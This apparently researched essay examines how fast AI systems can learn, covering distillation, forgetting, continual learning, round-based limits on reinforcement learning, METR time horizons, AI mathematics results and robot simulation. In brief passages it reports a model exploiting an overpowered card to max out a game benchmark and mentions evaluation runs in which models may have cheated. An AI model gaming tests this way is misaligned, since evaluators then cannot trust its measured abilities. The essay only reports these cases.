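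The number of teachers seems less of an obstacle. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model distilled from twelve specialists, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as having more than ten. Each question goes to one teacher, so the teachers' total work depends on the number of questions, not the number of teachers. Developers can also divide the work within a single field. *One to More, More to One* (2026) splits a programming model into experts on different categories of task and then recombines them. Liang and colleagues have scaled to dozens of specialists inside their company, and they report that at that scale a schedule long enough for the slowest subject becomes costly.

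### Experience that somebody else has lived

A system can also learn from people, or from records they left behind. A medical student can read in an afternoon about a trial that took ten years, and a model given an orchard's records doesn't have to wait for the trees to bear fruit. GPT-3 learned this way from a hundred lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar from 971,000 recorded games. Byrnes expected a future brain-like system to learn mostly from videos, books and virtual environments, with comparatively little handling of real objects at the end.

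Records, like a grandmaster's games, show what someone did but seldom how to recover from the mistakes a different learner will make. Imitation can also copy only the surface of a skill. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which student models learned a teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy. Some knowledge also never gets written down. A scientist can explain a discovery to others fairly easily, but a tennis player still has to practice, however much is explained.

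A more basic limit is that distillation creates no new evidence about the world. Thinking Machines showed this unintentionally when it distilled a mathematics model using a single question. After 5,120 attempts at it, the student roughly matched its teacher on a contest made up of other problems. One question can't contain that much mathematics, so the skill must have come from the teacher. Likewise, distillation can't supply the long-term effects of a new drug if no teacher or record contains them.

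A student model can still outperform its teacher. The combined Kuaishou model beat the image and video specialist on images and video. A model may also draw new conclusions from old observations. But learning how an untried action turns out requires either trying it or using a simulator accurate enough to replace the trial.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed put more weight on fresh experience than most developers do. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system's knowledge is always an approximation that it must keep updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". The success of distillation makes that hard to accept for skills that a teacher already has, but the warning is reasonable for skills that nobody has.

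### Forgetting

A model that keeps learning can lose what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Thinking Machines had this problem while building an assistant for its own staff. Training an existing assistant model on company documents taught it their contents but made it much worse at following instructions. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped, but no mixture preserved the original performance.

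They then distilled the original model's behaviour back into the new version, using general questions unrelated to the company.

| Version | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Developers could repeat this cycle, training on new experience and then restoring old skills from a saved copy. Sutton goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas behind a training method that he and Javed helped develop. He has a commercial stake in the claim, since he and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. The Thinking Machines result is good evidence that forgetting is mostly reversible, but it covers only one round, and a loss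 of two points each time would add up over a career's worth of updates.

### Can a model improve on the job?

Most users can't retrain a model after every piece of work. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saw this as the main reason companies weren't getting human-like labour out of AI. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. A human editor might start no better but would notice small mistakes, learn what the audience liked and be far more useful after six months. A model could learn some of this within a session but would lose it when the session ended.

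Patel compared the usual remedy, a longer prompt, to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. When a student tries once and makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

In the essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and his general outlook on AI progress became more optimistic in 2026. He thought solving the problem could have an enormous effect, because copies working throughout the economy could pool what they learned. One model would in effect be learning every job at once, and might become superintelligent without further improvements to its algorithms. That prediction depends on a favourable answer to Byrnes's question at a far larger scale than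 six or twelve specialists.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing whether something went well or badly and adjusting. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also cautioned that the rapid jump Patel described might not follow if learning from few examples takes a lot of computation.

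The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, questioned the saxophone comparison. A model can take in notes of hundreds of thousands of words, look up more when it needs them and write itself new tools. The teacher can also send in exactly the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as they like. Another advantage of notes over retraining is that any number of copies can use them at once, even copies of a different model. But notes can omit something important. Patel had seen a coding assistant undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

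In July 2026 the evidence favoured Patel. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), leading models repeatedly played the opening days of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, while keeping notes. Their scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. A guide written by an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, so poor notes were only part of the problem. A more detailed guide later helped more.

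Within three months the results had changed. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card, though the best human player had used it too.

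There is also evidence that models no longer always need more practice than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra solved levels of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in fewer actions than the human baseline. The comparison includes only levels that Astra completed, and it measures learning within a session, which Patel had already granted that models can do.

Professional work is a harder test. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave models 120 five-level tasks from 89 professional roles, along with feedback and a chance to revise. Feedback and revision raised the completion rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels, and it cleared all five in fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

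Patel's claim that models don't get better with practice was roughly right when he made it but is now too strong. His larger claim, that they can't learn a job over months as an employee does, has held up better, although results from a board game with playthroughs of a few hours can't settle it. In December 2025 he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that continual learning would arrive gradually, with a partial version in 2026 and human-level ability another five to ten years away. The gains in Earthborne Rangers fit his prediction of a partial version in 2026, but they came quickly enough to make his estimate for human-level ability seem too long.

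## Which steps of learning have to come one after another?

Copies can pool what they have learned, but none of them can act on a result that doesn't exist yet. A grower who wants to cross the two best trees in an orchard has to see the fruit before choosing them, and planting more trees doesn't change that. Adaptivity is how often a learner can look at its results and change what it tries next. Researchers usually count it in rounds. In each round, the learner plans a batch of trials, runs them, and sees the results only when the whole batch has finished.

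Some trials would have to come after others even if every result were exact. This limit is therefore separate from the critical batch size, which comes from noise in individual results.

### A corridor with a thousand doors

Suppose a corridor has 1,000 locked doors, each with ten possible codes. Each copy of the AI starts at the entrance and enters one code at each door it reaches. The right code lets it continue to the next door, and a wrong one ends the attempt. All the copies in a round start before any reports its results.

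Ten copies of the learner can try all ten codes at the first door, so one of them is sure to get through. At the second door, that copy can only guess. To be sure of passing two doors in one round, the learner needs 100 copies, one for each combination of codes, and each further door multiplies that number by ten.

| Copies per round | Doors opened per round | Rounds for 1,000 doors | Total attempts |
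|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one every nine rounds, at worst | about 9,000, at worst | about 9,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 334 | 334,000 |
| 1 million | 6 | 167 | 167 million |
| 1 billion | 9 | 112 | 112 billion |

Going from one copy to ten cuts the worst-case number of rounds by a factor of nine and wastes almost no attempts. Going from ten copies to a million cuts the number of rounds by only another factor of six and takes nearly 17,000 times as many attempts. Adding copies greatly speeds up the search for the current door's code, but does little to get through doors that no copy has reached yet.

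### The fewest rounds that could be enough

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved a minimum number of rounds for problems like this. They had in mind systems for which data is plentiful but changing the policy is slow, such as a recommendation service that has to test each new version before release. Their learner makes N attempts per round, each H steps long, and has to end up with a policy close to the best possible. For the hardest problems in the class they studied, it needs more than

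(H − 2) / (2⌈log_d(NH)⌉)

rounds, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The letter d stands for the feature dimension, roughly the number of quantities it takes to describe what an action does. In the hard cases, d is the number of choices at each step, and the exact feature dimension is up to 2d + 1.

With ten choices, a million attempts per round and 1,000 steps, NH is 1e9 and its logarithm to base 10 is 9. The formula gives 998/18, or about 55.4, so the learner needs at least 56 rounds. A thousand times as many attempts per round would lower the minimum only to 42.

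In the hard cases, only one choice at each step lets the learner continue, and nearly all the others lead to a 50% chance of the final reward. The learner has to find a single choice near the end that has slightly better odds. Wrong choices all look alike, so failing at one step gives no information about the correct choices at later steps.

The logarithm in the formula comes from the odds of guessing ahead. The chance that any of a million copies guesses nine unknown codes in a row is at most one in a thousand, so in almost every round the learner gets through fewer than ten more doors. For these numbers, the same proof gives a tighter limit than the formula does, showing that a learner with 99 rounds would fail more than 80% of the time. The systematic search in the table takes 167 rounds.

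The copies also have to try different things. If every copy in a round follows the same policy, with no randomness, they all enter the same codes and stop at the same door. Huang and colleagues proved that the minimum is then more than (d − 1)(H − 1)/2 rounds, however many copies there are. For the same corridor, that is about 4,500 rounds.

*One Policy is Enough* (Cisneros-Velarde, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) seems to conflict with this, because it found that copies following a single shared policy explore almost as efficiently as any more varied arrangement. It bounds the final error by the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√(KP) and the other roughly to 1/K, where K is the number of rounds and P the number of copies. Adding copies reduces the first term but not the second. A shared policy is therefore nearly optimal only if there are at least about as many rounds as copies, and a learner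 with that many rounds can have its copies do similar things with little loss of efficiency.

Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which used 700,000 batches of games and 5,000 processors. The batches overlapped, so they did not all have to come one after another. At about three seconds a game, at most about 11,000 games could be played in succession during the nine hours of training, which is still more than the 5,000 processors. AlphaZero may not have needed that many successive games, but if each had taken a day, 11,000 would have taken 30 years.

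### When a few rounds are enough

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner repeatedly chooses among options that give an immediate reward and don't affect what it can choose next. Every option is available from the start, so if only the final choice matters, the learner can test them all in one round and pick the one that did best.

A learner needs a few more rounds if the payoffs it loses while learning also count. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews results showing that about log log T rounds are enough for T trials. With logarithms to base 2, that is between four and five rounds for a million trials, and squaring the number of trials adds one more.

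A few rounds are enough because each can be much longer than the one before. With a million trials, the first four rounds might use 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000, and the fifth the remaining 367,000. After each round, the learner drops the options that are clearly worse. The remaining options are so close to the best that using them for a much longer round reduces the total reward only slightly.

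A task with several steps combines the two problems, because the learner has to both reach the later steps and compare its options there. In *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) designed a method that loses nearly as little as possible while using on the order of H + log log K rounds, where K is now the total number of attempts. They also proved that any method with comparable losses needs at least about H/log_A(K) + log log K rounds, where A is the number of actions. For a five-step task and a million attempts, their method takes about ten rounds, give or take a constant factor. For a thousand-step task, the number of rounds depends mostly on H.

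The corridor would be much easier if copies could start at any door. With 10,000 copies, ten at each door, the learner would know every code after one round. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, note that one round is enough for any small problem in which the learner can choose which situations to test. A programmer can often arrange this in software by loading a saved game, but can't start a learner in the tenth year of a real career.

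It would also help if a wrong code didn't end the attempt. A copy that could stay at a door and try each code in turn would get through the whole corridor in one attempt, without any update to the model. It would still have to wait after each try to find out whether the code had worked.

Even with free access, some problems take several rounds to learn. Johnson and colleagues let their learner test any situation and gave it exact answers, but some problems still required at least about log log d rounds. This is because the long-term value of an action depends on the value of whatever comes after it, which the learner doesn't know either. An unfavourable environment can link these unknowns so that many of them cancel out of every answer in the first round. The learner can then see what it is missing and aim its next questions there, but some of what remains can cancel out in the same way.

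In the proof, the number of independent unknowns can fall from d to d^(1/4) after one round and to d^(1/16) after two. If d were a trillion, that would be 1,000 and then about six. The number of rounds required therefore grows extremely slowly as d increases, and the requirement disappears if the number of actions is finite. In practice it might add a few rounds, while a corridor could add hundreds.

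| What the learner faces | Rounds, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| Every option open from the start, only the final choice counts | 1 |
| Every option open from the start, losses along the way count | log log T |
| Every situation open from the start, but unlimited actions and values that depend on one another | at least log log d |
| Later situations open only after the right earlier choices | at least H/log_d(NH) |
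| The same, with one fixed path per round | at least dH |

### From rounds to years

If each round has to wait for its results, learning takes at least

number of rounds × feedback delay

| Rounds | One second each | One day each | One year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 1 day | 1 year |
| 5 | 5 seconds | 5 days | 5 years |
| 56 | 56 seconds | 8 weeks | 56 years |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 1,000 years |

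Fifty-six rounds could take less than a minute inside a computer, but if each round's results took a year to arrive, the rounds would take 56 years, longer than the 32 years in the lifetime anchor.

A long delay slows learning much less when the decisions don't depend on each other. Suppose a new apple tree takes five years to fruit and a grower wants to compare 1,000 varieties. Testing them one after another would take 5,000 years, but planting them all at once takes only five. If the grower can plant only one a day, the first result comes after five years and the rest follow at one a day. But breeding a better apple through ten generations takes 50 years even with unlimited land, because the grower has to see each generation's fruit before choosing the next parents.

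The minimum learning time therefore depends on the longest chain of decisions in which each one needs the result of the one before. Ten separate corridors take no longer than one if enough copies explore them at once. A clinical trial is one round with a long delay, and it can also run alongside other trials unless its design depends on their results.

### How much of this applies to real learning?

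These are worst-case theorems. Huang and colleagues proved that for any learner with too few rounds, the class contains some problem that it fails with at least 18% probability. They didn't show that most problems are this hard, or that any particular job is. The corridor is hard because its codes are unrelated, so a learner that has opened 500 doors still knows nothing about the next code. If the codes followed a pattern, a good learner might work it out after a few doors and open the rest easily.

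Real tasks sometimes resemble the corridor. Huang and colleagues mention Breakout, a video game about knocking out bricks with a ball, in which a beginner never sees a nearly empty screen and so can't practise on one. They also mention treatments given in stages, where patients may drop out if the first stage doesn't help, leaving too little data to improve the second.

People's careers suggest that many jobs need fewer rounds than the worst case. A farmer who works for 40 years sees 40 harvests, so an experienced farmer's skill can't depend on 56 rounds of personal trial and error with annual results. Much of it must come from other people's experience, or from signs that appear within the season.

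Prior knowledge can save many rounds. If a hint narrowed each door from ten codes to two, a million copies could open 19 doors per round instead of six, and the corridor would take 53 rounds instead of 167. A record of one successful walk through the corridor would supply every code. More generally, according to Yin and colleagues, a learner can find a nearly optimal policy without new trials if it has enough existing data covering all the situations and actions that one of the best policies would involve.

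More data doesn't help if it never includes the right action. Yin and colleagues give the example of a mediocre doctor who always gives a certain kind of patient the same treatment. Even an infinite number of that doctor's records wouldn't be enough to tell whether another treatment works better. Somebody has to try the other treatment, which takes at least one more round.

Byrnes's example involves a different kind of order, because advanced algebra presupposes multiplication. He was cautiously optimistic that copies could study sufficiently different subjects separately, provided they merged and split again often enough. Liang and colleagues needed 18 hours to combine their six specialists. At that rate, a hundred merges would take 75 days.

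The chain may also be shorter than a human lifetime suggests. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes called 30 subjective years "way overkill", because the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults and didn't spend every minute of those 15 years learning efficiently.

Prerequisites of this kind are unlikely to add much real time. The textbooks already exist, so a model that has finished one lesson can start the next immediately. At one minute per lesson, a chain of 1,000 lessons would take about 17 hours. It would take years only if the model had to wait a day or more for the world to supply each new lesson.

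## How far has learning time been compressed for work done on a computer?

Mathematics and programming rarely involve a wait of that kind. A programmer who changes a line of code can often see the effect within seconds, and a mathematician doesn't need the outside world to test a step in a proof. This work is also easy to turn into training, because the whole environment is software. For example, a developer can start with a program that has a known bug and a set of tests that pass only once it is fixed, then make ten thousand copies of the program and give one to each copy of a model. If an attempt wrecks the program, the developer restores the original. Attempts can also start from a saved state partway through the task. The program runs as fast as the chips allow, and the tests produce a score without anybody reading the code.

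### One cycle of training

Reinforcement learning on such problems repeats a short cycle:

1. The training system picks a batch of problems with known answers or ready-made tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, all at the same time.
3. A checker scores every attempt. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it runs the tests. A correct attempt usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0.
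4. The training system compares each attempt with the others at the same problem.
5. It changes the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely, and the next cycle starts with the updated model.

A common way to do the comparison in step 4 is

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update pushes the model strongly towards the four successes and weakly away from the twelve failures. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

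DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave unusually full figures for this process in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the DeepSeek-R1 models. In each round of training, one of the models, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of 8,192 attempts. The system split these attempts into 16 batches and updated the model once with each batch. The whole run took 10,400 updates, or 650 rounds, and lasted about 198 hours on 512 chips. Each round therefore took about 18 minutes, and the model made 5.3 million attempts in all. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

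AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per question. At that pace, 5.3 million attempts would take a person about 120 years without a break, so the run compressed its experience roughly 5,400 times, close to the figure for the preliminary AlphaStar. A person would need far fewer attempts, though. R1-Zero had also already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which the 198 hours don't include.

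Such a run depends on quick feedback. If each round took a month instead of 18 minutes, the 650 rounds would last 54 years.

### From contest problems to open conjectures

By October 2026, models had moved from contest questions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One was the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. According to the conjecture, a wave can stay extremely concentrated only briefly, so at a typical moment it is much less focused than in the worst case. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

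OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof on 26 October 2026. It covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's models produced the proof on 18 October, and OpenAI had a version in Lean the next day. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. People still need to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant, but that is much less work than checking the argument. OpenAI then consulted outside experts about how to release the result before publishing it a week later.

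Those dates show how long the check took, but not the search. Search figures are available for another case, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found a "singularity", a point where the equations do break down. The search took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), and formal verification took another 17, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026). In total, the agents worked for 880,000 hours, or about a century, in less than four days.

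These times show how long a trained model took to solve a problem, not how long it took to learn. The sequence of results over the year is a better guide to learning time. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, and the Navier–Stokes result in September. In October, OpenAI released 372 papers at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the release in *The Mathocalypse*.

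In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen writes that GPT-5.5 made little progress when he gave it a question his 2016 paper had left open. About a month later, OpenAI sent him a solution from a newer system. That system may have had far more computation for its search, so better training may not explain the whole difference.

Understanding new results takes human time, unless people leave that to AI as well. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct, since it had apparently been checked in Lean, but expected to need some time to digest it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for the 372 papers, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them.

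### How long a task can models finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the approach. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

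Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, since the model has a 50% chance of success on a task with t = h.

The horizon doesn't show how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they need fewer steps. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be divided. A thousand separate one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix can reveal the next fault.

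| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | about 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

The figures for GPT-2 and o3 come from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and those for the Claude models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, Cotra expected the best model to reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she already felt that forecast was much too conservative.

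*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a work-week horizon for Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows from 12 hours to 40 in just over six months.

The trend is more reliable than any single figure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor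 of 2.3 either way.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the length of tasks AI can complete from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much larger advance than extending it from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

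### What longer tasks do to training

Faster models don't help much when the software they use is slow. Suppose an agent has to run a one-hour test suite ten times to fix a program, and spends five minutes thinking before each run. The job takes 10 hours and 50 minutes. An agent that thinks ten times as fast takes 10 hours and 5 minutes, only 7% less. Developers can often divide the tests among many machines, but they can't do this with a single program that has to run from start to finish.

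Longer attempts also yield fewer rewards per hour. The results below are for a hypothetical 650 rounds like DeepSeek's, run on 8,192 machines, one for each attempt in a round. They compare attempts that take a minute with attempts that take a day, leaving out the time for updates.

| | One-minute task | One-day task |
|---|---|---|
| Scores per machine per hour | 60 | 0.04 |
| Scores a day on all machines | 11.8 million | 8,192 |
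| Time for one round | 1 minute | 1 day |
| Time for 650 rounds | 11 hours | 650 days |

Both runs produce 5.3 million scores, but the second takes 1,440 times as long and uses 1,440 times as much machine time. More machines would allow bigger rounds but not shorter ones, and bigger rounds reduce the number of rounds needed only up to the critical batch size. Each score in the second run is also less informative, because a single number covers a day's work that may contain thousands of decisions.

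Long tasks are usually also harder, so more attempts fail. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, all 16 attempts at a problem will fail 85% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from 16 days of machine time.

Several things can reduce this delay. The agent may need only a few hours for what takes a person a day. A checker can give partial credit for each test passed, or a second network can estimate how an attempt will end, as in OpenAI Five. Developers can also start attempts from saved states. If they could divide a day-long task into 24 stages and start attempts at every stage, a round would last an hour and 650 rounds would take 27 days. But each stage would need its own score, and a stage that looks successful may leave a hidden fault for a later one.

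### When the experiment is a training run

AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, but many experiments involve training a model to find out whether a new method improves it. Ten week-long experiments that each depend on the last take ten weeks, however quickly the researcher writes the code. Learning to do such research by trial and error would take even longer, since 650 rounds of week-long experiments would take 12.5 years. Researchers can save time by using small models and testing many ideas in parallel, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

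Evidence on how much experiments slow AI research is still indirect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants still had to run the script to find out whether a change helped. The hours count only active human work, so the elapsed time may have fallen by less.

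For research as a whole, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study that says AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, if experiments took up half the original time, the pace could at most double, and only if AI reduced the time for everything else to nothing. But the pace would also double if experiments took up a quarter of the time and AI made the rest three times faster. We therefore can't tell from the overall figure how much of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments.

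When METR tests a finished model, it runs the model six times on every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory this takes about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks and needs restarting, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

### Is it the computer or the checker?

Models don't seem to improve as quickly at writing a research plan as at proving a theorem, although both consist of text, so being digital doesn't seem to be enough for fast improvement. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own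 work, and none met its standard for an employee.

These comparisons are suggestive but not controlled, since designing an evaluation may be harder than writing code or have fewer good examples to learn from. Programming offers a closer test, because people and automatic tests can judge the same piece of work. On SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software projects, the projects' maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, for reasons such as poor code quality. Maintainers also reject some human code that passes its tests, so the models' habits may not explain every rejection. Still, both standards were applied to the same kind of digital work, and the models did much better on the automatic tests than in the maintainers' reviews.

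Results from inside companies support this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work with METR-style horizons estimated from general capability scores. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap could arise because METR's human testers are new to each task, whereas employees know their own projects and may finish the same work much sooner. That alone seems unlikely to explain a factor of 33, and Naam attributes the difference to real work being much messier than benchmarks.

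OpenAI's October announcement gives an example of how an automatic checker can save time. It contained three results produced by computers, in mathematics, computer science and physics. The proof checker Lean had already confirmed the first two, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. The third concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. According to 杨, experts including a Nobel laureate were still reviewing it.

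Automatic checkers can be slow, so having one isn't enough to compress learning time. A training run produces an exact score without human judgement, but the score may take months. Not every skill needs its own checker, either. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was not trained specifically for mathematics, and outside mathematicians checked its proof by reading it. Skills learned on problems with quick scores can evidently carry over to problems without them, though the results from METR and Epoch AI suggest that they carry over less well to work that requires judgement.

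AI can also extend what a computer can check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Eight months later, OpenAI had a proof of local smoothing in Lean within a day. Once models can translate an argument into Lean that quickly, developers can train on proofs written in ordinary language without waiting for an expert to read each one. Research plans have no equivalent of Lean, and the surest way to judge one is to carry it out.

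## How much real-world practice can simulation replace?

A computer can calculate roughly what would happen if a robot made a movement, although it can't verify the movement the way Lean verifies a proof. A program that does this for a whole scene is a simulator. Thousands of copies of a policy can practise in a simulator day and night without damaging any hardware when they fall, and developers can restart the simulation from any moment. In the formula for wall-clock time, simulation reduces the share of experience that has to be gathered in real time, provided that what the policy learns still works on the real robot.

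### Physics engines

The older kind of simulator is the physics engine, a program such as MuJoCo into which people have written the laws of motion. It works through a scene in small steps of time:

next state = f(current state, action, settings)

The state lists the position and speed of every part of the robot and of every object around it. The action is a set of motor commands, and the settings are quantities such as mass and friction. To teach a robot to walk, developers typically follow these steps:

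1. They describe the robot's body and the ground to the physics engine.
2. They run thousands of copies at once and use reinforcement learning to train one policy on all the copies' experience, with a reward for moving in the requested direction and staying upright.
3. They load the finished policy onto a real robot.

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulator that ran thousands of legged robots in parallel on graphics chips, with tasks that became harder as training went on. Training took minutes, several orders of magnitude less than in earlier work, and the resulting policy could be used on a real robot. Even at normal speed, 4,000 simulated robots practising for 15 minutes would together gather 1,000 hours of walking, which would take one real robot about six weeks without a break.

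Companies now use the same method for humanoid robots. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the startup Figure collected "years" of simulated walking in a few hours, and that its real robot then walked without any adjustment to the policy. Even two years in four hours would be a more than 4,000-fold compression, comparable to AlphaStar's.

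A simulator also saves time when researchers change the robot's design or the policy's inputs. They can generate all the practice again overnight, whereas earlier recordings from a real robot may no longer be usable.

### Where the real machine behaves differently

The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from a simulator to a real robot. Stanford's lecture notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* trace it to a mismatch in the equation above: the same action from the same state leads to a different next state in the simulator than in reality.

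Friction gives a simple example. Suppose a robot pushes a block along a table and lets go when the block is moving at half a metre per second. The block slides a distance of

v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.3, the block slides 4.3 centimetres. If it is 0.2, the block slides 6.4 centimetres, and a gripper that closes where the simulator predicted will miss by two centimetres. Friction is hard to measure in advance because it changes with dust, moisture and wear.

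Contact makes such errors worse. While an arm moves through empty air, a small mistake in its position stays small. When a finger meets the rim of a cup, an error of a few millimetres can make the difference between gripping the cup and knocking it over. Soft materials are also hard to simulate. A simulator can describe how a rigid box is placed with only a position and an orientation, but it has to approximate the countless ways a cable or a shirt can bend.

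Sensors differ too. Real cameras have glare and blur and sit slightly out of position, so the policy may misjudge a scene even if the simulated physics is right. The simulator also lacks events nobody thought to include, such as a label that peels off and sticks to the gripper.

A simulator doesn't have to be exact, though. *Discussion and Open Problems*, part of a review of the subject, points out that closing the gap in performance between simulation and reality matters more than closing the gap in physics. A robot that constantly corrects its balance can walk well even if the simulator had the robot's weight wrong.

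### Making reality look like one more variation

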